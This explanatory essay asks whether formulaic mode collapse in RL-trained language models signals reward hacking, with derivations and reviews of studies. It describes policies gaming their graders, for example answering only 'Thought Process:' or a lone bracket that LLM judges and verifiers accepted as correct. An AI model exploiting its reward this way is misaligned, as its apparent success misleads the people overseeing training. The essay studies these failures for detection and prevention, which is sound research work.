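# Mode collapse into formulaic outputs as a sign of reward exploitation

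## What are mode collapse and reward exploitation, and why would one be a sign of the other?

Mode collapse occurs when a generative model's outputs concentrate on a small part of the range of acceptable outputs. In a language model, it shows up as a stock opening, a fixed layout, an answer it gives repeatedly, or the same ending on every story. Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, occurs when a model in training earns reward through an error or gap in the scoring instead of by doing the task. The two often appear in the same training runs, and some researchers treat the collapse as a symptom of the exploitation. The inference is tempting because repetition is easy to see, while an error in the scoring usually stays hidden.

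### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to every possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning treats the model in training as a probability distribution over responses, called the policy, and changes that distribution in a loop. The policy samples one or more responses to a prompt, and a grader gives each response a numerical reward. An update to the model's parameters then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the loop repeats with new prompts. The grader may be a rule-based checker that compares an answer with a stored solution, a second language model acting as judge, a vote among the samples, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human preferences.

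Training against a reward model of this sort goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give a clear account of it. Working at OpenAI, they showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward model r by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

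where x is the post, y⁺ the summary people preferred, y⁻ the one they rejected, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred summary's score pulls ahead of the other's. Finally they trained the policy π to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It penalizes the policy for departing from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used it to deter the policy from collapsing to a single mode and to keep its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model had seen. The same penalty therefore guards against both mode collapse and reward exploitation.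 If a developer lowers β and both appear, that alone does not show that either caused the other.

Many recent training runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each response against the others sampled for the same prompt. In its usual form, the update weights response i by

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

PPO, an older method, needs a separate network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network with the scores of a group of responses, as Bajaj (2026) explains in *Evaluation Blindness*. A response's score therefore matters only relative to the others in its group. A small undeserved bonus puts a response ahead of the others, and when their scores are nearly the same, dividing by the spread of the scores magnifies the bonus.

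### The test for reward exploitation

Detecting reward exploitation requires a gold check, which is a more trustworthy measure of quality, such as careful human comparison, that isn't used in training. When a model exploits its reward, the training reward typically keeps rising while the gold check score falls.

Stiennon and colleagues ran this test on an early version of their reward model, training policies with different values of β and asking people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation produced better summaries. With heavier optimisation, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. Bajaj points out that reward and KL curves can look healthy throughout such a run, and that only a separate gold evaluation reveals the decline.

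The summaries from a heavily optimised policy in that series are also very alike. One summarises a post about taking up gymnastics and another a post about a replacement at work who watches Netflix all day, yet both describe somebody who "stubbornly postponees" something, followed by a run of question marks, a complaint about "negatively effecting" progress or productivity, the misspelling "thoght", and a plea for a change of policy. Both still convey the rough gist of the post, so the policy's output still depended on its input. Human comparisons established that the policy was exploiting its reward, so exploitation and formulaic output occurred together in this case.

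### Where the term mode collapse comes from

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). In this method, a generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. The generator is trained to make the discriminator mistake its samples for real ones, while the discriminator is trained to tell them apart. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained too long without an update to the discriminator would turn too many different random inputs into the same output, a failure they called "the Helvetica scenario".

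Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) also calls this mode collapse. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare in practice, but partial collapse is common. A partially collapsed generator makes many images with the same colours or textures, or several views of one dog. The name comes from the modes, or peaks, of a probability distribution. Real data have many peaks, and a collapsed generator covers only some of them. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) proves that the best generator against a fixed discriminator maps every input to a sample that the discriminator rates most likely to be real.

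*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) traces mode collapse to the discriminator examining each sample alone, so nothing in its signal pushes the generator to vary its samples. Most graders of language models also score each response alone, so the thousandth copy of a good joke scores as high as the first. Mode collapse in a GAN is ambiguous, though, because the discriminator may be judging every picture correctly. A generator that produces one dog over and over may be producing a flawless picture of a dog, and then the only fault is the lack of variety across the set.

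Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models. Its author, who writes as Janus, found that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered questions like "are bugs real?" with nearly the same noncommittal reply each time, often putting more than 99% probability on a single next token. Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF. A follow-up post of March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that the model had been trained by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, and that it showed more collapse than the RLHF model did. Janus recalled discussing the behaviour as an effect of RLHF with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. Janus could not remember exactly how the assumption had formed,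 but wrote that the model's behaviour had strengthened it because RLHF seemed a likely explanation.

### Why a flaw in the grader might produce a template

Suppose a reward model adds a small bonus to any answer that ends with an offer of further help. Every batch of prompts then reinforces the closing offer. Real skills are reinforced only by the prompts that call for them, because doing the task well means something different on each prompt, and what the policy learns from a chemistry question carries over only partly to a cover letter. A flaw that works on every prompt should therefore push the policy toward the same output on every prompt. This argument can be used in reverse as a diagnostic. A template, meaning a phrase, structure or answer that recurs with little dependence on the prompt, suggests a source of reward that doesn't depend on the prompt either.

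*Mysteries of mode collapse* recounts an anecdote that Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, told Janus. OpenAI had accidentally over-optimised a policy against a reward model for positive sentiment, and the policy then continued every story it was given towards a wedding party, in at least one case by breaking off the story and starting an unrelated one. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not look into it further. The anecdote doesn't include a separate check of the outputs' true quality, so it illustrates the link between mode collapse and reward exploitation but doesn't test it.

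Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues made the claim explicit the next year in *SuperHF* (2023), writing that "one clear symptom of reward hacking is Mode Collapse". Their training method samples 16 responses to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, and fine-tunes the policy to imitate it, subject to a KL penalty weighted by β. Some of their models had drifted into apologetic refusals, invented claims to work in tech support at a large company, and irrelevant platitudes at the end of each reply. To measure this, they paired responses from the same test dataset and scored how similar their wording was using METEOR, a machine translation metric. A policy built on the LLaMA language model earned the highest rewards when β was zero, but its responses were very similar to one another. With β at 0.35, its reward was slightly lower and its responses were barely more alike than those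 of the original model.

That experiment does not fully support the claim it accompanies. The reported score came from a second reward model trained on the other half of the same preference data. The two reward models tended to agree, so the second is a poor check on true quality. Mukobi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare eight models, but not the one trained without a penalty. They also use "reward hacking" inconsistently. They first describe it as poor output that scores high, but a few paragraphs later they include repeating "a single good strategy," which is a different problem because the repeated reply is good.

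They cited *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, for the link between collapse and hacking, but the review treats the two separately. It lists reward hacking under problems with the reward model and mode collapse under problems with the policy, which can arise even when the reward accurately reflects human evaluations. Tomasz Korbak makes a similar distinction in his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). He argues that reward hacking makes collapse worse, but that collapse is distinct from a misspecified reward because maximising reward alone already means searching for the one highest-scoring text.

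Papers from 2026 still link mode collapse to reward exploitation. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a category, "Reward-Form Hacking", for policies that converge on reward-maximising templates whatever the input, which makes the link true by definition. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes a GRPO run, with β set to zero, in which a slide-making agent ended up calling a single tool, and attributes this to a success signal that the tool returned unconditionally. That diagnosis rests on an identified error in the reward, and the repetition only drew attention to it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) says that reward hacking in fine-tuning "often manifests as increased n-gram repetition" (repeated sequences of words). Its evidence is a repetition score, which was 11.51 for the starting model, 13.58 after training with a rival method and 7.52 after training with its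 own. The score alone does not show whether the repetitive text earned undeserved reward.

### Exploitation, benign convergence and non-exploit collapse

Three invented cases show how different causes can leave the same mark on the page.

Suppose a company trains a model to summarise customer emails, using a reward model trained on examples in which the better summaries happened to end with a recommended action. The summariser learns to end every summary with "Recommended action: follow up with the customer", even when the customer wrote only to say thank you. This is reward exploitation, because reward rises while staff who compare the summaries with the emails find them less accurate than before.

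Another model converts dates into a standard format. Before training, it sometimes wrote "3 March 2024" and sometimes "03/03/24". After training, it always writes "2024-03-03", the format the instructions specify. This is benign convergence, a harmless loss of variety that occurs when the reward is correct and one way of answering is best.

Mode collapse can also happen without reward exploitation, which is called non-exploit collapse. Suppose a third model suggests weeknight dinners, and its grader scores each suggestion fairly, with lentil soup very slightly ahead of a hundred other dishes. The model learns to recommend lentil soup to everyone, including people who got the same suggestion the day before. Each answer deserves its score, but the service is worse because the suggestions no longer vary.

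Where to draw the line between the email case and the dinner case is open to dispute. I think it is more useful to call something exploitation only when the grader scores individual responses above their worth. One could also say that a grader with no measure of variety has a gap, which the soup exploits, but then nearly all harmful repetition would be exploitation by definition, and repetition could not serve as a sign of it. Bajaj's case studies separate the two failures in much the same way. In reward hacking, a gold evaluation of the outputs reveals the loss of quality. In mode collapse, the individual outputs are good on the dimensions measured, and only a check on the whole distribution reveals that anything is missing.

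Benign convergence can be better than variety. Casper and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes. It does better to answer "probably" every time than to answer "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time.

A result in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that collapse alone reveals little about whether a policy is exploiting its reward. Suppose the policy answers a question several times, and the grader gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the others. The probability of the answer the policy already favoured then converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. If it is wrong, the policy earns full reward for an error. Telling the two cases apart requires the correct answer, which the grader does not have. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the corresponding point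 about token entropy, the average uncertainty of the policy about its next token. Low entropy means that the model finds its own continuations predictable, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

### What a diagnostic sign has to do

Two rates describe how well a sign works. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of exploiting runs that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of runs without an exploit that it flags. A developer looking at a templated model wants a third quantity, the probability that this particular run involves an exploit. That depends on the base rate b, the share of all comparable runs in which exploitation occurs:

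P(exploit | template) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

If templates are as common in runs without exploits as in runs with them, then s equals f and the expression reduces to b, so a template gives no information about whether a run contains an exploit. If exploitation is rare, even a modest false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones, because far more runs have no exploit.

Each of the three quantities has a plausible weakness in this setting. Sensitivity is lower when an exploit varies with the prompt. For example, a coding model that writes a different special case to pass each faulty test may never repeat itself. False alarms occur when outputs converge for benign reasons or collapse without an exploit. In the dinner case, the alarm is useful even though the diagnosis of reward exploitation is wrong.

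The base rate of reward exploitation varies. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when detectable hacking becomes dominant as language models learn to code. The onset varied substantially between training recipes and even between repeated runs, and the initial rate of hacking did not determine it. The same template may therefore deserve little suspicion in one run and much more in another, or later in the same run. Deng and colleagues also note that interventions during training create an incentive to obfuscate hacking. If a developer starts to penalise repetition, the exploits that survive will tend to be less repetitive, so repetition will become a less sensitive sign of exploitation.

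## Does optimising a reward narrow outputs even when the reward is right?

Even a perfect reward narrows a policy's answers to any one prompt, and under common settings it narrows them severely. Much of this can be derived from the mathematics of the training objective. How often a template falsely suggests reward exploitation depends partly on this narrowing.

### Reward with no penalty

Take a single prompt, and let r(y) be the reward for response y. Without a KL penalty, the aim of training is to maximise the average reward

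J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Suppose the policy gives a 10% probability to a response worth 0.9 when another response is worth 1. Moving that 10% to the better response raises J by 0.01. Some move of this kind remains available for as long as any response below the best has any probability, so at the maximum all the probability sits on the best response. If several responses tie for best, J is the same however the probability is split among them.

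Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Better exploration doesn't prevent it, because a policy that had tried every possible sequence would still settle on the one with the highest reward. A better reward doesn't prevent it either, a point Korbak repeated in his thesis. They list tasks, from translation to code generation, in which researchers saw fluency and diversity fall under reward maximisation. The list doesn't separate sound rewards from faulty ones, so the case that collapse happens even with a sound reward rests on the algebra.

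Korbak and colleagues see reasons to preserve a model's full distribution of responses, though they concede that someone who wants a document summarised might care only about the single best summary. The spread of a model's answers can be used to measure its uncertainty. The single most probable output is also often poor, so sampling many answers and comparing them can work better.

### What the KL penalty changes

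With the penalty, the objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π_ref is again the frozen reference model. To find the best policy, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Put this into J and the reference terms cancel, leaving

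J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical, so J is largest when π = π*.

Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. On their account, this is why the penalty preserves the fluency and diversity of the original model. How much diversity survives depends on the numbers, and the easiest way to see that is to compare two responses, a and b. Z cancels from their odds:

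π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

Suppose a question has two correct answers, both worth 1, and the reference model gives one of them nine times as often as the other. The rewards are equal, so the exponential is 1 and the odds stay at 9:1 for every value of β. At β = 0.1, the odds of a wrong answer worth 0 relative to a correct one fall by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Outputs become less varied only because errors become rare, which is benign convergence.

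Now suppose one answer really is better than the others by 0.1, and all of them were equally likely to begin with. The last column below puts numbers on the dinner example, in which one dish is slightly better than a hundred others.

| β | Odds of the better answer multiplied by | Its share against one rival | Its share against 100 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.6% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
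| 0.01 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

The grader's scores are correct throughout this table, but a tenfold reduction in β is enough to change the output from a barely noticeable preference for lentil soup to lentil soup nearly every night.

### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same odds formula to argue that loss of diversity is built into the training objective under common settings. They call a target distribution multimodal if every high-reward response has a high probability, and they show that common settings specify a target that is not multimodal. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as one with the same probability under the reference model. Their conference version,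 *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), adds that this holds "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

When two answers have equal rewards, weakening the KL penalty does not improve the rarer answer's odds against the other, because the penalty's weight, β, drops out of the formula. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence, which some researchers have tried in order to increase diversity, also leaves those odds unchanged. When rewards differ, β can determine which response is more probable. In one small simulation, a response worth 0.75 started out more probable than a response worth 1. The formula predicts that the better response becomes more probable when β falls below about 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10. A strong penalty can therefore keep a policy favouring a familiar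 answer that the grader correctly scores as worse.

Their test on a real language model produced more collapse than the formula predicts. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one run ended up giving only one answer. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured, but the formula predicts that equal rewards will leave the starting odds unchanged. It can't explain the runs that settled on 2 at all.

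The choice of objective still made a difference. When GX-Chen and colleagues raised the reward for rarer good answers just enough to cancel the reference model's preference, many runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often. For the 9:1 pair at β = 0.1, the increase for the rarer answer would be 0.22.

The narrowing can also be small. In a second experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on open-ended requests, scored by a reward model. Ten samples contained an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before training and 3.96 after, a difference well within the measurement error. Diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 on their scale, while diversity of wording rose.

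Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason why equally good answers might drift apart. In the average reward J, each outcome's reward is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, so a common outcome gets a larger update than a rare one. They model a policy with one adjustable score per outcome, and show that following the gradient of J changes the odds at the rate

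d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more probable one pulls ahead, and its growing lead makes it pull ahead further. They conclude that collapse is inevitable, even among outcomes with equal rewards.

The equation is correct for their model, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If every outcome earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the odds don't change. If some outcomes are wrong, the correct ones have positive advantages, but these shrink as the wrong ones disappear. For the 9:1 pair, if half of the policy's answers are wrong at the start, the equations give odds of about 80:1 when the error rate has fallen to 1%, and about 800:1 at 0.01%. This is a severe loss of variety under a correct reward, but it is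 slower than the exponential divergence that Sinha and colleagues describe, so a run that stops early keeps some of the rarer answer.

They also write that the equation holds with or without a KL penalty, as long as the objective remains expected return. But a penalty changes the objective by adding a pull back towards the reference odds, so the penalised optimum stays at 9:1 while the unpenalised policy drifts away from it.

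In one experiment, an agent on a grid could finish at either of two places for the same reward. Thirty-five paths led to one place and seven to the other. GRPO with a bonus for randomness found both places early in training, but nearly every sample ended at the one with more paths. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred within the group kept the agent reaching both places.

They then trained Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google, on puzzles with many valid solutions. The researchers had listed every valid solution in advance, and a response earned a reward only if it matched one of them. The figures are the share of valid solutions that turned up in samples from the trained model:

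| Task | GRPO | GRPO with frequency correction |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

A complete list of valid solutions leaves little room for grader error, so this result is good evidence that a policy can miss most valid solutions without exploiting the reward. But it compares training methods, so it doesn't show how much GRPO narrowed the model it started from. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes a related pattern in reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, where a model's accuracy on a single attempt often rises while its chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts falls.

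Random sampling can also narrow outputs to one of several correct answers. According to *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), GRPO on average preserves the relative odds of correct solutions, contrary to Sinha and colleagues, but nothing restores those odds when random sampling shifts them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) simulated a policy with three equally correct tokens. Even when all three started equally likely, random differences in the samples led GRPO to settle on one, while the total probability of a correct answer stayed high. Such drift could explain the runs that settled on 2.

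### A possible response need not be a likely one

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) include a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict all of this. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, they train one model to slip errors into mathematical reasoning and another to catch them. They argue that if the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, then so does π*, because π* multiplies each of those probabilities by an exponential, which is always positive. They conclude that the policy can't collapse onto a few responses.

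The proof is sound, but a probability above zero can still be too small to matter. Juneja and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.01 and added an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, with the same coefficient. Under GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for combining the two, the optimum depends on the reward divided by 0.02. An inserted error earns 1 if it fools the other model and 0 if it is caught, so the successful error gains a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The unsuccessful one remains possible, but nobody would see it in a sample. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that π* concentrates on the highest-reward responses as the coefficient approaches zero.

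### Adding an exploit

Now suppose the grader mistakenly gives a reward of 1 to a certain string, whatever the question, even though the string answers nothing. The reference model produces this string once in a million responses. Correct answers also earn 1, and everything else earns 0. With β = 0.05, the probability of each response worth 1 rises by a factor of e²⁰, about 490 million, relative to each response worth 0.

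On an easy prompt, the reference model answers correctly 10% of the time. Optimisation multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and the exploit by the same factor, so the exploit remains 100,000 times rarer than a correct answer and makes up about 10⁻⁵ of the optimal policy's responses. A developer could read thousands of responses without finding it.

Suppose the grader, penalty and exploit are the same as before, but the prompt is hard and correct answers have a reference probability of only 10⁻⁷. Multiplying by e²⁰ gives the exploit a weight of about 485 and correct answers about 49, against roughly 1 for all the failures combined, so the exploit's share is about 91%. At the optimum, then, an exploit that earns no more reward than a correct answer still dominates when correct answers have a lower reference probability than the exploit.

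Changing β can't alter the ratio between the exploit and the correct answers, since both earn the same reward, but it does determine whether they displace the wrong answers. At β = 0.1 on the same hard prompt, the exploit's share is about 2%, and most responses are ordinary wrong answers. Halving β raises that share to 91%. The grader has the same flaw at both settings, but a developer who saw the template appear after weakening the penalty could easily blame the weaker penalty instead.

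An exploit can also overtake correct answers on easy prompts if the grader scores it higher. At β = 0.05, it would need about 0.58 of extra reward to match the frequency of correct answers that start out 100,000 times more common. A checker that gives only 0 or 1 can't give an exploit that extra reward, but a learned reward model might, because its scores have no fixed maximum.

These figures suggest that a template caused by an exploit should appear mainly on the prompts a model finds hardest, so an average over all prompts could hide it. Developers can test this prediction by varying prompt difficulty.

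### Why real training can end up somewhere else

The optimum, π*, is the policy that training would reach if it solved the problem exactly. *DISA* (2026) points out that PPO and GRPO never use π* as an explicit target. They follow a gradient estimated from samples and limit how much each update can change the policy. A run may stop far from the optimum.

A policy also has to sample an exploit before training can reinforce it. Suppose each update uses 1,000 hard prompts with 16 responses each. An exploit with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per response would first appear after about 60 updates on average, and a correct answer with a probability of 10⁻⁷ after about 600. Until one of them appears, every response earns 0. *ExTra* (2026) shows that a GRPO group with identical rewards contributes nothing to the reward gradient, so only the KL term, if there is one, acts on the policy. The exploit has a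 10 in 11 chance of appearing first. If it does, training begins to reinforce it before the policy has found a correct answer, and the run could end with the exploit well above its share at the optimum.

GRPO also tends to magnify small differences in reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) analyses the extreme case where one response in a group of G earns a positive reward and the others earn zero. That response's advantage is √(G − 1), whatever the size of the reward. In a group of 16, an undeserved reward of 0.01 therefore pushes the policy as hard as a full reward of 1, since both give an advantage of about 3.9. At the penalised optimum with β = 0.05, the same 0.01 would raise a response's odds by only 22%. A tiny grader error could thus affect training much more than the formula for the optimum suggests, at least on prompts where no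 other response earns a reward.

Many runs have no KL penalty. The exploit and the correct answers in the example then tie for the highest reward, and the objective does not favour either. The outcome depends on the starting probabilities, on which response the policy finds first, and on the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe. The training method *SAGE* addresses a similar concern by reshaping the reference model instead of removing the penalty. According to its summary, removing the penalty can lead models to exploit flaws in the reward, while keeping it can concentrate learning on approaches that already dominate.

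### One prompt or many

The variety of a model's answers to a single prompt, written H(Z|X), can fall to zero whether the reward is correct or faulty. Giving the same answer every time to the same question is therefore weak evidence of exploitation.

Repetition across unrelated prompts is another matter. For a prompt x, the optimum is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

and a correct reward usually favours different responses to different prompts. A policy could give one fixed answer to each of ten thousand questions and still produce ten thousand different answers. Its input dependence, written I(X;Z), which is how much a response reveals about its prompt, would remain high. If the model instead gives the same answer to unrelated prompts, narrowing within each prompt doesn't explain why the answers match.

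A reward that ignores the prompt, such as the bonus for closing with an offer of further help, would explain why the same formula appears across different kinds of question. Suppose that bonus is 0.1, and the reference model ends 1% of its responses to every prompt with such an offer. At β = 0.02, the bonus multiplies the odds of an offer by 148, so about 60% of responses to every prompt include one. Spillover between prompts is another possible cause, because the same parameters produce every answer, so an update made for one prompt can change the response to another. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to this kind of coupling between tasks when the reward comes from a majority vote among a model's own samples.

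Even a bonus that doesn't depend on the prompt can be correct, if users really do value an offer of further help that much. The formula gives 60% whether or not the bonus is deserved, because the reward enters it only as a number.

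## In which documented cases was a fixed answer or action the exploit?

In the clearest documented cases, a policy stopped doing its task but kept earning reward. Depending on the case, it produced the same opening line, stray bracket, final answer or tool call for every prompt. Benign convergence can't explain these outputs, because none of them could be the best response to thousands of different prompts. The cases differ in how much of the output became uniform and in whether the problem was visible in the training curves.

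### A judge that accepted "Thought Process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found their case by accident when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions with reference answers. The grader was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from the same family about ten times as large. It was given the question, the reference answer and the smaller model's response, and it output YES if the response matched the reference, for a reward of 1, or NO if it didn't, for a reward of 0.

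During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence from the starting model surged. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions from the same collection. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Most of the rest got variations on that sentence. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses. They contain no answers, so the judge was clearly wrong even without a gold check.

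The run had a KL penalty, but at β = 0.01 it was too small to do much against a response that gained a full point. The weak penalty doesn't explain why one opener replaced the others. In later tests the judge accepted "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." at almost the same rates, between 67% and 91% depending on the questions. One opener may have taken over because the starting model already tended to produce it, or because of chance in the sampling.

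To find out how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges with ten responses that contained no answer: a blank space, three punctuation marks, the two openers, and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five test sets, three of them mathematical. Because every response was wrong, the share a judge accepted is its false-positive rate.

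| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for any response and test set | "Thought process:" on MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 24.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 55.2% |
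| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 10.8% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, the newest general-purpose models tested, did better than Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but both could still be fooled. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the MATH problems, though to none of the questions in one of the general sets. Every judge in the table dates from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

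All the judges that consistently resisted the test responses had special training. Zhao and colleagues made the two Master-RMs by taking 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, cutting each to its first sentence, and labelling it NO. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the mixture. None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data, so the resistance carried over to strings the judges hadn't seen. The judges also lost little accuracy on ordinary answers. However, the test used a fixed list of strings, and a policy in training can try others.

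Qwen2.5-72B was far easier to fool than GPT-4o, but a developer who chose between them by their agreement with human verdicts on real responses would have seen almost no difference. Qwen2.5-72B's kappa was 0.88 and GPT-4o's was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Larger judges weren't consistently better either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, acceptance was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, where the judge was nearly useless on real answers. It rose at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest judges solve the problem themselves, match their own solution to the reference answer, and output YES without really evaluating the response.

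They tested this by removing the question from the judge's prompt. For Qwen2.5-72B, average acceptance fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, so the explanation fits the math results much better than the general reasoning results.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a vote among five verdicts had mixed effects. This approach cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on one general set, but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K.

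### An accurate verifier that accepted a bracket

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tried to reduce how often rule-based mathematics checkers reject correct answers. Such checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but the ones in this study rejected 14% of correct answers on average. A checker might reject "45°", for example, when the stored answer was π/4. Huang and colleagues sent the rejected answers to a language model to check again.

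The first verifier was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as its developers had released it. The second was the same model, which was fine-tuned on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. Of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned verifier recognised 62%, up from 49%. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, up from 68%.

They used each version to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions as a gold-standard check. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward jumped, and towards the end of the run GPT-4o's grades fell steeply. Most of the exploits were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long run of meaningless text.

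Training with the original, less accurate verifier showed no such divergence. The best policy trained with it averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.6% with the fine-tuned verifier and 55.0% with rules alone. The fine-tuned verifier also failed on other data. The gap opened at around step 400 on a second mathematics dataset and after about 200 steps on a general science dataset. The policy from the science run scored 35.9% on a graduate-level science test, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

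GPT-4o is an imperfect gold-standard grader here. Its grades closely matched human ones on ordinary answers, but Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a bare colon as a correct answer to up to 24% of the questions in a test set. If it also accepted some of the brackets, it overstated the policy's quality and the real gap was wider than the one measured, so this error would not undermine the finding.

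It is less clear why the policy exploited only the fine-tuned verifier. Huang and colleagues tested the original and fine-tuned verifiers directly with 13 kinds of fake answer. Fine-tuning raised the acceptance of empty symbols from 23.6% to 29.5% but lowered the acceptance of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%. Yet the policy used gibberish against the fine-tuned verifier and not against the original. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original. It may also be that the policy, by chance, never produced a bare bracket. Either way, a training run without an exploit doesn't show that the grader can't be exploited.

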